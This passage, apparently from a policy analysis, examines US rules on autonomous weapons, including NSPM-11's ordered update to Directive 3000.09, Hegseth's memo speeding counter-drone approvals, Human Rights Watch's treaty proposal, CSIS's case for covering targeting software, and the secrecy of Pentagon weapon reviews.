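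The programme separates the software that keeps the aircraft flying from the software that controls its actions on a mission. The flight software has to work on every flight, while the mission software can start with simple tasks, such as holding a position beside a fighter, and take on harder ones as testing continues. A government-owned set of interfaces should allow the Air Force to replace the mission software without redesigning the aircraft. By February 2026, the Air Force was integrating mission software from Collins Aerospace on one design and from Shield AI on the other.

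In a related project called VENOM, the Air Force has been fitting several ordinary F-16s with autonomy software. Pilots on board can start and stop the software, so testers can try out mission functions with someone ready to take over before relying on them in an uncrewed aircraft. This order is sensible, but a function that depended on occasional help from the pilot will need new evidence that it works without one.

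None of these steps necessarily triggers a senior review. Air Force officials have said that a person will decide when the aircraft use weapons. If the fighter pilot also selects each target, the aircraft are only semi-autonomous. The directive is harder to apply if the Air Force wants the aircraft to keep fighting after they lose contact with the pilot.

### The update ordered by NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that the 2023 version was still the reference point at a congressional hearing on 16 September. No updated text is known to have appeared by early December.

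The memorandum calls for faster adoption and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", but it also requires testing and says that AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A supervised weapon that fires without human approval could meet that definition. The memorandum also orders standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days, with publication only "where appropriate".

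Reviewing the policy every year makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly, but it also makes the policy less stable. The rules could change every year while a contractor spends five years developing a weapon.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write part of the policy, the existing review process, into law. The Arms Control Association reports that the bill would also require ways for operators to supervise and stop weapons, records of how the weapons select targets, and a central record of failures and near misses. The bill would give the operational test office more work while the Pentagon is proposing to cut that office's budget. Much of the text comes from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, reports that Reed is in line to chair the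 committee in January 2027, so the proposal could return if it fails this year.

The Pentagon is building a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Its planners want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If the command succeeds in buying drones faster, testers and reviewers will have more systems to examine.

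### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

In a memo dated 28 September 2026, Hegseth told officials to treat delay in approving counter-drone systems as an operational risk, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). Small drones had been flying over American bases, and commanders complained of slow approvals for radio frequencies, software and safety.

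ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* sets out the main changes. When tests suggest low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim or time-limited approvals while staff finish the paperwork. They must use earlier approvals and test results from other parts of the government to speed up their own decisions. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Lawyers should generally finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. If an authority has not answered a request after 30 days, the requester must tell Hegseth's office.

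Reusing a review is reasonable if the conditions match. A net-firing interceptor that worked at a desert base will have the same motor and software at a base beside a city, but a falling drone is much more likely to hit someone there. Whoever reuses the evidence has to check which parts depend on the location. Interim approvals also need a firm end date, or they become permanent approvals based on less evidence.

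The memo gives officials an incentive to approve requests, because anyone who refuses one has to sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, and approvals carry no equivalent duty. Many counter-drone weapons are exempt from the directive's senior reviews, either as supervised defences against materiel or as jammers, so the safety and legal reviews that Hegseth wants to speed up are among the main checks left on them.

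The memo does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety, and it does not change the rules on when troops may use counter-drone weapons, according to a Pentagon press release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Hegseth issued a corrected version dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, found that this version dropped a line about coordinating a fielding review with a particular deputy general counsel. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's lawyers through the task force's legal adviser. The Pentagon did not explain the change.

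### Speed and flexible judgment

The Pentagon's argument for speed is strongest for defensive weapons. People at a base without a working counter-drone weapon can die while officials finish a review, and those deaths count as much as deaths caused by a faulty weapon. Requiring a person to approve every shot would make defences against massed missiles useless. The standard of "appropriate" judgment allows stricter control of a weapon hunting vehicles near a town than of a gun protecting a ship at sea.

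The Pentagon also says that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the Pentagon gave this assurance when asked about a revised targeting doctrine. The doctrine, approved in April 2026 but not released, envisages AI starting actions while people monitor, and says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The assurance describes current practice, and the directive does not require a human in the loop for these decisions.

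Hegseth has also resisted limits from suppliers. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) describes a dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that wanted its contract to prohibit use in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth insisted on being able to use its products in any way the Pentagon considers lawful, and the company sued after the government moved to stop using them. A contract is a poor way to decide whether AI may be used in such weapons, since the Pentagon can buy from another company.

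### The case for binding limits

Human Rights Watch, which has campaigned on autonomous weapons since 2012, wants a treaty that would prohibit those that operate without meaningful human control and those that target people, and regulate the rest. The group argues that machines cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage, that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a machine's decision, and that letting a machine choose to kill a person violates human dignity.

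It objects to the Pentagon's approach partly because the same department writes the directive, interprets "appropriate", grants waivers and can issue a new version whenever it likes. That criticism has become more persuasive since the White House ordered annual revisions and the Pentagon cut its independent testers.

A treaty requiring "meaningful" human control would set a standard about as vague as "appropriate" human judgment, and the states most likely to build autonomous weapons may refuse to join. Inspectors could not verify compliance by examining a munition's hardware. A ban on targeting people would at least be clearer than a standard of control. For the United States, a law that fixed the review process, required independent testing and recorded near misses would be easier to achieve than a treaty and would address much of the complaint about discretion. It would not address the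 objection based on dignity, which applies even to a weapon that never makes a mistake.

### Targeting software

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that officials apply the directive to the drone or missile, while the important decision increasingly happens in software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and chooses which weapon to use. A missile that only flies where this software sends it may not look like an autonomous weapon. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

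CSIS wants the United States to experiment with autonomy now. It points to Ukraine, where a single drone strike typically takes a crew of three to six, and argues that only software can reduce that number when an army uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month.

The proposal makes sense for software that gives the final order. The directive arguably covers such software already, but it excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and a developer could claim that exclusion for a program that only sends instructions. CSIS goes too far when it suggests including any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That could bring in mapping and supply software, and three senior officials could not review all of it properly.

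A new definition would still not cover software that recommends a target and leaves a person to approve it. According to Military Times, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told the September hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that someone supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time. Testers could measure this by inserting wrong targets into an exercise and counting how many the operators reject. If operators approve most of the wrong targets, the approval step should not count as a safeguard, whatever class the weapon is in.

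### Reviews that nobody outside can check

The Pentagon has published the questions its senior reviewers ask but almost nothing about their conclusions. It has released no list or count of the weapons they have approved, rejected or sent back. In 2023 a Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell AP whether the department was assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. Britain does not normally publish its legal reviews of weapons either.

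Some secrecy is unavoidable, because an enemy who knows which decoys fooled a weapon will use them. But because of this secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether the directive has stopped a bad weapon, improved one or delayed a good one. The lack of known rejections could mean that the services propose only sound designs, that they keep weapons semi-autonomous to avoid the review, or that reviewers approve whatever reaches them.

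The law described by AGORA requires the Pentagon to add legal reviews to its existing reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Each waiver notice must be unclassified, with any classified details in an annex. The committees could therefore publish the number of waivers and the reasons for them without revealing how any weapon works.
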